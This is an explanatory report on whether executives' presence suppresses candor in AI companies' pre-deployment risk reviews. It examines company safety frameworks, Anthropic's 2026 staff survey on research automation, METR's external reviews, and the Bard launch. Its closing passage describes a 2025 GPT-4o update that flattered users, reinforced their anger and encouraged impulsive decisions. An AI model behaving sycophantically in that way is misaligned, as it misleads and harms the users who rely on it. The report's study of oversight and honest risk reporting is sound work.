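# Does the presence of senior decision-makers suppress candor in AI risk assessments?

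## How AI risk assessments are run, and how held-back judgments can be detected

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or taking over much of the work of AI research. They also report what they think could go wrong. The tests, the reports and the sign-off make up the pre-deployment assessment. Much of the assessment is measurement, but somebody has to interpret the results, and the people best placed to do so mostly work for the company that wants to release the model.

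Candor here means saying in the review what one privately believes about the risk, including doubts and unwelcome findings. Employees may find that harder when a senior decision-maker is listening, meaning someone who can approve or stop the release or who controls the careers of the people reporting. People worried about this long before AI. Hospitals, space agencies and central banks have all had reason to ask whether staff report differently when the boss is present, and most of the usable evidence comes from such institutions. Applying that evidence to AI requires knowing how the companies run their reviews.

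### From the first tests to the board

A new model usually already has users inside the company by the time anyone writes a formal risk report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. It lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. So testers may well form their opinions among colleagues who are working with the model and have come to like it.

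The formal record begins with evaluations, standard tests of what the model can do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model undergoes automated tests, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. Red-teamers, whom the company hires or assigns to attack the model, hold a debrief on what they got it to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and the European Union, lists expert red-teaming among the evidence the company uses to check the automated results.

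No test settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards). OpenAI describes this decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. In February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated AI research, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the company's most advanced models, contains a similar admission. In a meeting, a reviewer can slant an opinion about what a test score implies much more easily than the score itself, so this judgment is where a lack of candor could change the outcome.

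Each company then passes the opinions upwards by a different route. The table compares the arrangements at OpenAI and Google with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | In-house experts draft a Risk Report | Staff assess the remaining risk, adding a structured safety argument at the critical thresholds |
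| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees | A board committee reviews decisions; the board can reverse them | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision, and in some cases must approve it | Escalation procedures, with no body named |

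OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, the group is meant to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing severe risks. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The members who give leadership the last expert opinion therefore depend on leadership for their seats, and a split within the group could reach the chief executive as one recommendation. These arrangements do not prove that members hold back their judgments.

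Under Anthropic's policy, internal feedback goes with the finished report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy), and afterwards to the board and the trust, a separate oversight body. This matters for candor because an objection that the drafters rejected can still reach senior decision-makers. The procedure does not specify whether the objection keeps its author's name or wording. It applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. For a single model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company promises a separate published analysis.

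Google discloses the least to outsiders, though Google (2026) does say that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. Such vagueness is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk governance was 20%, and they found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They scored documents, some of which the companies have since replaced, and a company may run better meetings than it describes.

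Anthropic's procedures, OpenAI's appendix on decision-making and Google's governance section assign responsibility for paperwork and sign-offs, though Google's barely does so. None of the companies states in these documents who attends the meetings, or reads the message threads, in which testers give their views. An executive could attend every red-team debrief or none and still comply.

The arrangements are also changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model came near a critical level of hacking ability. The same month, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI disputes this and says the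 team remains. If the report is right, people with some seniority now make more of the risk judgments.

### Rank, attendance and attribution

Complaints about "the boss in the room" usually conflate three conditions that a company could change separately. Rank is how much power the person receiving a judgment has over the release or the speaker's career. Attendance is whether that person is in the meeting or thread while people give their judgments. Attribution is whether anyone can trace a judgment to the person who gave it.

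Rank, attribution and attendance can easily occur separately. A tester who signs a memo that the chief executive reads the next morning faces rank and attribution without attendance. If the chief executive watches the results of an unsigned poll appear on a screen, there is attendance without attribution. A meeting of equals may feel informal, but it exposes everyone in it if the minutes name each speaker and then go to senior managers.

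The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Asking executives to leave the meeting does not help if people stay quiet because their names can be traced and the minutes still circulate. If people hold back because an executive speaks first, frowns, or asks a skeptical question of the first person to raise a concern, they have already done so by the time names are removed from the written report.

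A report without names can be anonymous or confidential. It is anonymous if nobody, including the person who collects it, knows who wrote it. It is confidential if the collector knows the writer's name but keeps it from those in charge. Confidentiality lets the collector ask follow-up questions, check that the writer knows the subject, and notice when five complaints come from one person. But the writer has to trust the collector, who has to withstand pressure from above. Anonymity requires less trust but breaks down in small teams. If only three people ran the virology tests, a detailed remark about virology effectively identifies its writer.

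Anthropic has a channel for staff to report possible breaches of its policy, either anonymously or by name. A tester who thinks colleagues followed every step but still misjudged the risk has no breach to report, and must rely on the ordinary feedback round.

Outside assessors can in principle collect doubts that staff would not voice to management. Anthropic wants its external reviewers to have incentives to be candid, and bars them from holding a financial interest in the company, a condition its paid employees can't meet. But even a well-chosen outsider may have trouble passing on what staff say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is working inside OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can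 establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that it declined. So if a researcher has a hunch that the evidence doesn't yet support, and management won't attest to it, the hunch probably won't be made public.

### Why people hold back

Silence here means deliberately holding back a concern, as distinct from having none. Fear is the obvious reason for it, but Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied a slightly different one, the feeling of having little power compared with others at work. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), they ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across a wide range of industries. Feeling powerless was a key factor in silence, and its effect was significantly smaller among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input.

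The two surveys can't show which way the influence runs, since people who habitually keep quiet may come to feel powerless as a result. The experiment is better evidence of direction, but a laboratory can't reproduce the effect of a boss who controls a person's next promotion. The finding about openness is more useful here. It suggests that executive attendance is not a single condition, because a vice-president who visibly wants bad news may have quite a different effect from one who wants a launch date.

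Futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing, affects candor separately from fear. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, a summary of management research for practitioners, describes speaking up and holding back as distinct behaviors that are only very weakly correlated. Speaking up depends on whether people expect it to make a difference, while holding back depends on psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish or humiliate someone for raising a problem. An employee can offer many suggestions and still withhold the one concern that feels dangerous to raise.

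Sending executives out of the room might reduce fear, but it also removes the people who could act on a concern, and testers may not bother raising one with someone they see as a go-between. UNC Executive Development says that managers without the authority to act on ideas often avoid asking for them, because asking creates an expectation they can't meet. If a middle manager chairs a review on behalf of an absent executive, testers could feel safe speaking and the review could still turn up few concerns.

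People may hold back even when they don't fear their boss. A junior tester may defer to an executive who built earlier models and presumably knows more. This is sometimes sensible, but it goes wrong when the executive's expertise is in training models and the question is about virology, or when the executive is relying on the tester's judgment without saying so. People also tend to agree with earlier speakers. If the first two reviewers call a result reassuring, the third may hide a doubt and agree, so the fourth hears three votes of confidence when only two were sincere. This can happen among equals, and it is one part of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a group's wish for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives.

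Reluctance to deliver bad news can also make people hold back, even if they fear no punishment and expect to be heard. After a team has worked for months and the launch is days away, nobody wants to be the person who spoils it. Even with no executive present and no one lying, each author in a chain of reports may soften the message a little, so that "we could not rule this out" becomes "we found no clear evidence of this" two documents later.

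### Comparing private judgments with stated ones

Meeting records don't show the judgments people held back, so an investigator needs to know what people thought before the meeting. In an invented example, a company asks its reviewers, privately and before any discussion, how likely a model is to cross a danger threshold, and their answers average 20%. In the meeting, with executives present, the same reviewers' answers average 12%.

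It would be wrong to call the missing 8 points suppression. Colleagues bring evidence to a meeting, correct each other's mistakes and point out safeguards that someone had overlooked, and a reviewer who changes an estimate for those reasons is doing the job properly. What the company needs is a comparable group that discusses the same model without executives. Say that group moves from 20% to 18%. The effect of attendance is then the fall in the first group minus the fall in the second:

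(20 − 12) − (20 − 18) = 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It removes whatever discussion does on its own, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved alike.

The 6 points measure the effect of executives' attendance, which can include persuasion as well as intimidation. Executives may, for example, know about a safeguard that the testers have not heard of. A second private poll, after the meeting, would help separate the two. Suppose reviewers who met with executives now privately say 16%, while those who met without them say 18%, the same as they said aloud. Of the original 8 points, ordinary discussion accounts for 2 and persuasion by the executives for another 2. Reviewers held back the remaining 4 points, the gap between the 16% they believe and the 12% they stated.

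A group's average or median estimate can hide which reviewers held back. Suppose eight of ten reviewers privately estimate a risk at 10% and the other two at 60%, for an average of 20%. If those two lower their estimates to 20% in front of executives and the other eight don't change theirs, the average falls to 12% but the median stays at 10%. A company that reported only the median would miss that its two most worried reviewers had cut their estimates by two-thirds. Their private estimate of 60% may be a mistake that discussion rightly corrects. But if those two ran the relevant tests, their opinions are the ones the company most needs to hear.

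Assessments do change in both directions for legitimate reasons. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, the company had concluded that the model did reach that level. Someone who saw only the two verdicts could not tell whether new evidence had changed people's minds or whether some had believed the second verdict all along.

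Whether people give their opinions in speech or in writing also affects what they say. Company lawyers may discourage staff from writing down doubts that a court or regulator could later read. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so an email reading "I think we are over the line" is potential evidence. A company that compared private spoken opinions with a written report might therefore find a large gap even if no executive was involved in the review. To isolate the effect of executives' presence, both groups in the comparison have to answer in the same medium, with either everyone named or everyone anonymous.

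A company could run such a test without much expense, but it should assign executives to groups at random. Executives presumably go to the reviews that matter most, so comparing the meetings they attended with the ones they skipped would confuse the effect of their presence with the difficulty of the case. The number of meetings matters more than the number of people, since ten reviewers who hear the same remark from the same vice-president are not ten independent observations. With only a few major releases a year, it would make sense to divide the reviewers of one model into several small panels and send executives to half of them. The private polls also have to be private, because reviewers who suspect that management can see their first answers will hold back there too, and the measured gap will shrink where the problem is worst.

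The sign-off procedures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include the first step, a private estimate before discussion. Anthropic's round of internal feedback is the closest to it, but staff give that feedback on a draft that already contains a conclusion.

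## Anthropic's 2026 staff survey on whether a model could replace a researcher

In early 2026, Anthropic collected individual judgments from its staff before reaching a conclusion about a model. It then followed up with the people whose answers implied more risk, and the final count of such answers was lower than the initial one. Only sixteen people took part, and there is no evidence that an executive pressured any of them. Both the initial and final answers are public, which is rare, so outsiders can estimate how much the follow-up may have changed the result.

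### The survey and the follow-up

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that capable might speed up AI research so much that the company's ways of assessing and limiting risk could no longer keep up.

Anthropic had automated tests of whether a model could replace a researcher, but they had stopped being useful because Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Each test sets a task that a capable researcher could do, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be above it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model, with an experimental setup, made one piece of code run 427 times faster. The company estimated that a 300-fold gain would take a human expert about 40 hours. Anthropic therefore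 based its finding mainly on a survey of its own staff, and admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

Anthropic asked sixteen technical staff whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months, given better scaffolding and tooling (the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

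Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reporting that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Elsewhere in the system card, the company gave the result as 0 of 16.

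This explanation is plausible. A drop-in replacement has to manage its own work for weeks, and Anthropic stresses that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks is not enough. Several respondents thought the model had the "raw power" for the job, and with some help it had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day. Someone who had seen this could easily answer yes, then change to no when reminded that the model would have to work alone.

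But if five of the sixteen people misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, for example by picturing a more experienced researcher than Anthropic intended. Anthropic did not follow up with them. The survey's highest estimate of the productivity gain from using the model was 700%. If the person who gave that estimate had also answered no, the two answers were as odd a combination as anything the five had written.

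The choice of respondents probably also lowered the number of yes answers. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The company reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it conceded that people who use a model less find it harder to judge. A drop in yes answers from one survey to the next could therefore reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in candor.

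The survey cannot have been anonymous, because Anthropic knew whom to message, and its main purpose was to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two final decision-makers. Both attribution and rank could therefore have discouraged candor. Whether senior staff were directly involved is harder to judge, because Anthropic's account of the survey does not say who sent the messages. A message from someone who sets salaries could affect candor differently from one sent by a fellow researcher.

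The respondents had less reason to fear spoiling a launch than the word "threshold" suggests. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to hold the model under a security standard it already used, and to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already promised a report of that kind for Opus 4.6. It had not set in advance how many yes answers would cross the threshold. It expected a model that good to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of the company's work, and five out of sixteen might well have fallen short. Zero looked much firmer than the original 11, 3 and 2, but Anthropic could probably have published those figures and reached the same decision.

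### METR's review

The result soon carried over into a second document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which covers the company's models as a whole. The report rated the risk from automated research "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as "far from" fully automating research in important fields. In the system card, Anthropic had placed the model in a "gray zone" where it was unclear how close it was to the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because replacing a junior researcher is a lower bar than automating a whole field. But the Risk Report's summary did not convey how unsure the company was about the lower bar.

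Most of what outsiders know about the survey's wording comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It began the review in March, and Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some details of the follow-up.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards. The survey opened with a statement in bold that the answers would be a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The most important question was in a table about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the title and opening might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the stricter level out, and that the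 table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do. METR did not think it improper to tell staff what the survey was for.

METR reasoned that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in direct messages than on a form. It had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It rated the follow-up, the framing and the small sample as minor issues.

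METR graded each problem by whether it was likely to change the report's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. A procedure could therefore alter every yes answer in a survey and still count as "minor" if other evidence supported that conclusion. The rating gives little information about how much the follow-up distorted the count.

METR's original version of the review also made a more serious complaint. Anthropic had written in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It then told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question the second time, and that in its view this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote in its summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It rated this a significant issue,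 and dropped it from the updated version only because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

| | Unlikely (below 50%) | Likely within three months | Possible already | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As METR would have reported them | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic recorded a no for this employee, who had answered yes and did not clearly withdraw that answer when asked again. The analyst may have correctly inferred what the employee meant, but the headline presented that inference as the employee's belief.

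METR considered the answer options a bigger problem than the messages. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people privately put the chance at 40%, they would all choose that answer, and the company could truthfully report that nobody expected the model to cross the threshold. This could happen even if nobody felt any pressure. Respondents had no way to record a worry that fell short of an even chance, and a chance well below 50% may be enough to matter when the outcome is dangerous.

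In its review, METR also questioned whether staff could answer accurately. Its earlier randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge these effects well, especially the upper limits of a model they have not used much. Even candid answers might therefore have been wrong.

METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any important field, not on the survey. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

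### How a one-sided recheck biases a count

Following up only the yes answers would bias the result even if nobody felt any fear. An invented example shows why. Of sixteen staff, three truly believe the answer is yes and thirteen believe it is no. The question is confusing, so each person has a 15% chance of ticking the wrong box. The expected number of yes answers is

(3 × 0.85) + (13 × 0.15) = 2.55 + 1.95 = 4.5.

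The company then questions everyone who said yes, and all of them answer honestly. This removes the mistaken yes answers and leaves 2.55, which is below the true figure of 3. The missing 0.45 represents people who meant yes but ticked no, whom the company misses because it doesn't recheck the no answers. Rechecking only the no answers would instead give an overcount of 4.95, while rechecking everyone would give 3.

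Suppose that half of the respondents who meant yes withdraw that answer when questioned. They could do so without being frightened, because someone asked to clarify an answer may infer that it was unexpected, and a person who was 55% sure may decide that the sender knows better. The expected count of yes answers then falls to about 1.3, less than half the true number.

In this example, honest rechecking would almost never turn three real believers into none, because all three would have to tick the wrong box at the start, which has a probability of 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If each has a one-in-two chance of giving way, the probability of a zero rises to about 19%. With only one believer, the probability is 15% if everyone replies honestly and 57.5% if the believer is as likely as not to give way. A published zero is therefore fairly good evidence that no sizable group of staff was worried, unless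 people were giving way, but poor evidence that no one was worried.

The same arithmetic can test Anthropic's account, in which nobody meant yes. With a 15% error rate, sixteen people would then produce five or more yes answers only about 8% of the time, which is possible but a little unlucky. If the question was more confusing and 30% of people misread it, the expected number of mistaken yes answers would be 4.8, close to the five Anthropic saw. A more confusing question makes it easier to believe that all five were mistaken, but if the confusion ran both ways, it also makes the eleven no answers that Anthropic left alone harder to trust.

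### The August report and its private version

By August, Anthropic's next Risk Report had adopted a different danger threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the period before AI began to speed it up. This was closer to what METR had asked for in May, when it objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged the new threshold unmet but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

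METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger investigation, and this time Anthropic let it read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of that version with the public one. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its best guess in the private version was slightly under two, and it suspected that even this was an overestimate, yet it called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

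In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Public readership and commercial secrecy explain the difference in wording better than staff softening their views in front of executives, since the senior decision-makers presumably had the franker, private version. Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, because a rival would learn little from hearing that the figure might be slightly above two when the public text already implied that it was below. A company may also be reluctant to announce that it could have crossed its own warning line while it is still unsure.

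System cards published in the autumn gave numerical estimates of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model, and says METR's figure rose to about 1.9 once it included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. These estimates come from trends in test scores, which, unlike survey answers, can't be changed by persuading a respondent in a direct message. They still depend on the analyst's judgment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. An analyst who felt pressure to report a figure below two could therefore have chosen a defensible method that produced one.

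### Outside evaluators as listeners

METR's larger investigation also gave Anthropic's staff someone outside the company to talk to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at the company, finishing in late October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

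The interviews produced detail that a form with three boxes would have missed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. Brinsa, who relays both remarks without naming the speakers, also reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, a disagreement that a summary like "0 of 16" would have hidden.

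Anthropic's informal polls were much less careful. Staff voted by adding emoji to a post in Slack, the company's messaging system. In October, respondents estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows everyone in a channel the running tally and who added each emoji. The resulting social pressure may well push estimates up, since few people at an AI company want to appear to benefit least from its product. Staff who shade their answers therefore may not always make a model look weaker.

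METR's interviewers have no say over anyone's promotion, which gives staff one less reason to hold back. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for access and had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, so staff had to assume that someone at the company would read a draft. It is unclear from these terms whether managers sat in on interviews or could find out who had said what. With only about fifteen interviewees, colleagues might also recognize a distinctive opinion without a name attached.

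In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An employee could therefore speak frankly to METR and change its conclusion without the public learning what the employee had said.

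The evaluators' terms have nonetheless improved. During the spring review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR said at the time that it wanted to limit the company's power to redactions. In METR's industry-wide pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve the text, though METR cautioned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". By November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

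In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim was for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who work alongside staff can hear doubts in conversation that staff would not put in a survey. But a tester who writes to an evaluator on a company system may reasonably wonder who else can read the message.

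Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center which also hosts some of those employees. These ties are a serious weakness in an auditor, but they could help as well as hurt when evaluators are listening to staff. People confide more readily in someone they know, but a friend may be slower to publish something that would embarrass them or their team. Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful if Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

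### What a better survey would do

Most of the faults in the Opus 4.6 survey are easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a fuller account of how long respondents had used the model and with what access. It also recommended more precise answers, either by adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or by letting people write any percentage. Percentages would have shown whether the eleven "no" answers meant 2% or 45%, and whether a follow-up had moved someone from 60% to 45% or to 5%, changes that look identical on the original form.

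The company should send every respondent the same follow-up, in the same words. With sixteen respondents, that means eleven more messages. If a survey is too large for this, the company can recheck a random sample of both the yes and the no answers. Before seeing any results, it should also decide which combinations of answers count as inconsistent, so that a respondent who reports an enormous productivity gain but answers no gets the same query as one who reports a tiny gain but answers yes.

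A neutral party, such as an embedded evaluator, should send the messages. The evaluator could keep the names and pass on only the answers and the reasons for any change, which would make the survey confidential rather than anonymous. Anthropic would need to promise the evaluator that it would not ask for the names, and staff would need to believe that promise.

Anthropic could test whether the questioner's rank affects the follow-up by randomly assigning half the respondents to the evaluator and half to a manager, with both using the same script. If the manager's group lowered its estimates more, the difference would be an estimate of rank's effect on the answers. Eight people in each group would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the company would have to repeat the exercise over several models and pool the results.

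Whatever method it uses, the company should publish the first answers next to the revised ones. Anthropic did include the original split in its system card, and without it METR's readers could not have known that the number of yes answers had fallen from five to zero. The headline would have been more informative if it had included both rounds of answers. Eleven of sixteen staff first answered no and five answered yes. After a follow-up with those five, four had changed to no and one had not directly answered.

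## Concerns that were voiced and overruled: Google's Bard in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025

Before launch, testers reported misgivings about Google's chatbot Bard and a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the companies released them anyway. Both products went wrong soon after release, which often leads outsiders to assume that nobody inside the company dared to object. The two cases can't show how common silence is, because journalists can only report objections that somebody made. They do show that candid warnings can fail, and sending executives out of the meeting probably wouldn't have helped in either case.

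### The edited review of Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release a rival. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023, describes a meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the research and safety executives on the company's review council. Walker told them that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed products for possible harm, attended the meeting. She later told her staff that Walker's message had been "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

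Many employees still objected. In February 2023 one wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. Another employee reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash.

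In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

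These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In her statement to the Times, Gennai gave a reason for removing the recommendation and didn't deny removing it. An edited document can list more risks and still be less alarming if the editor lowered the severity of the worst ones. The dispute is over whether her corrections were right, and settling it would require comparing the two versions. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* repeats the charge that she edited the reviewers' responses, but its single anonymous source may have been one of the people who spoke to the Times. Google called the claims old and inaccurate.

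Whoever is right about the corrections, the reviewers wrote down what they believed, including the conclusion their superiors least wanted. If the warning was weakened, it happened after the reviewers submitted it. The head of a review group may have good reasons to edit, since reviewers can misunderstand a product or exceed their brief. The danger is that readers of the edited document can't tell which judgments are the reviewers' and which are the editor's.

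Neither the Times nor Bloomberg established whether Google's senior leaders saw the original recommendation. The leaders either rejected it knowingly or approved the launch without learning that two people who had examined the product wanted to stop it. Anonymity would not have protected the recommendation, because an editor can delete a sentence from an unsigned document as easily as from a signed one. More contact with senior people might have helped in this case, because an executive who had sat down with the two reviewers would have heard the recommendation directly.

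Seniority could still have affected candor one level up. Gennai had heard Walker's message, and in December she had told her own group that a score of 80 or 85 percent on "fairness" might be enough for a launch. The reporting doesn't show whether she felt pressure from above, agreed with the company's strategy, or found mistakes in the evaluation.

### Three ways a warning can fail

The Bard review shows why it is risky to conclude from a reassuring final report that reviewers kept their concerns to themselves. In the table's invented example, a tester privately thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will cause serious harm. The company releases the model in all three rows, but for different reasons.

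| | Tester believes | Tester reports | Decision-maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Filtering | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Overruling | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Withholding happens when someone stays silent about a concern, which psychological safety and anonymous reporting are meant to prevent. Filtering happens when someone between the tester and the decision-maker shortens, softens or removes the warning, whether or not they mean to. Overruling happens when the decision-maker receives the warning intact and releases the model anyway.

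Withholding and filtering would produce the same 40-point gap between the tester's private belief and the figure that reached the decision-maker, so an investigator needs the tester's original submission to tell them apart. A company can also address filtering fairly easily by sending the original along with the edited version. Anthropic comes close to this by forwarding internal feedback to the chief executive with the finished risk report. NASA also came close when it used recorded dissent, a named objection in the decision record, before the space shuttle Discovery's 2006 launch.

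Overruling testers is sometimes the right decision. They can be wrong, and a company that gave each of them a veto would rarely release anything. Managers also sometimes act on concerns. In 2020 Google withheld Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, because it judged Meena too risky, according to three people who spoke to the Times. A decision-maker who overrules a warning should be able to explain why other evidence outweighed it. OpenAI has given such an explanation for GPT-4o and admitted that its decision was wrong.

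### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of being honest or useful. It flattered them, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

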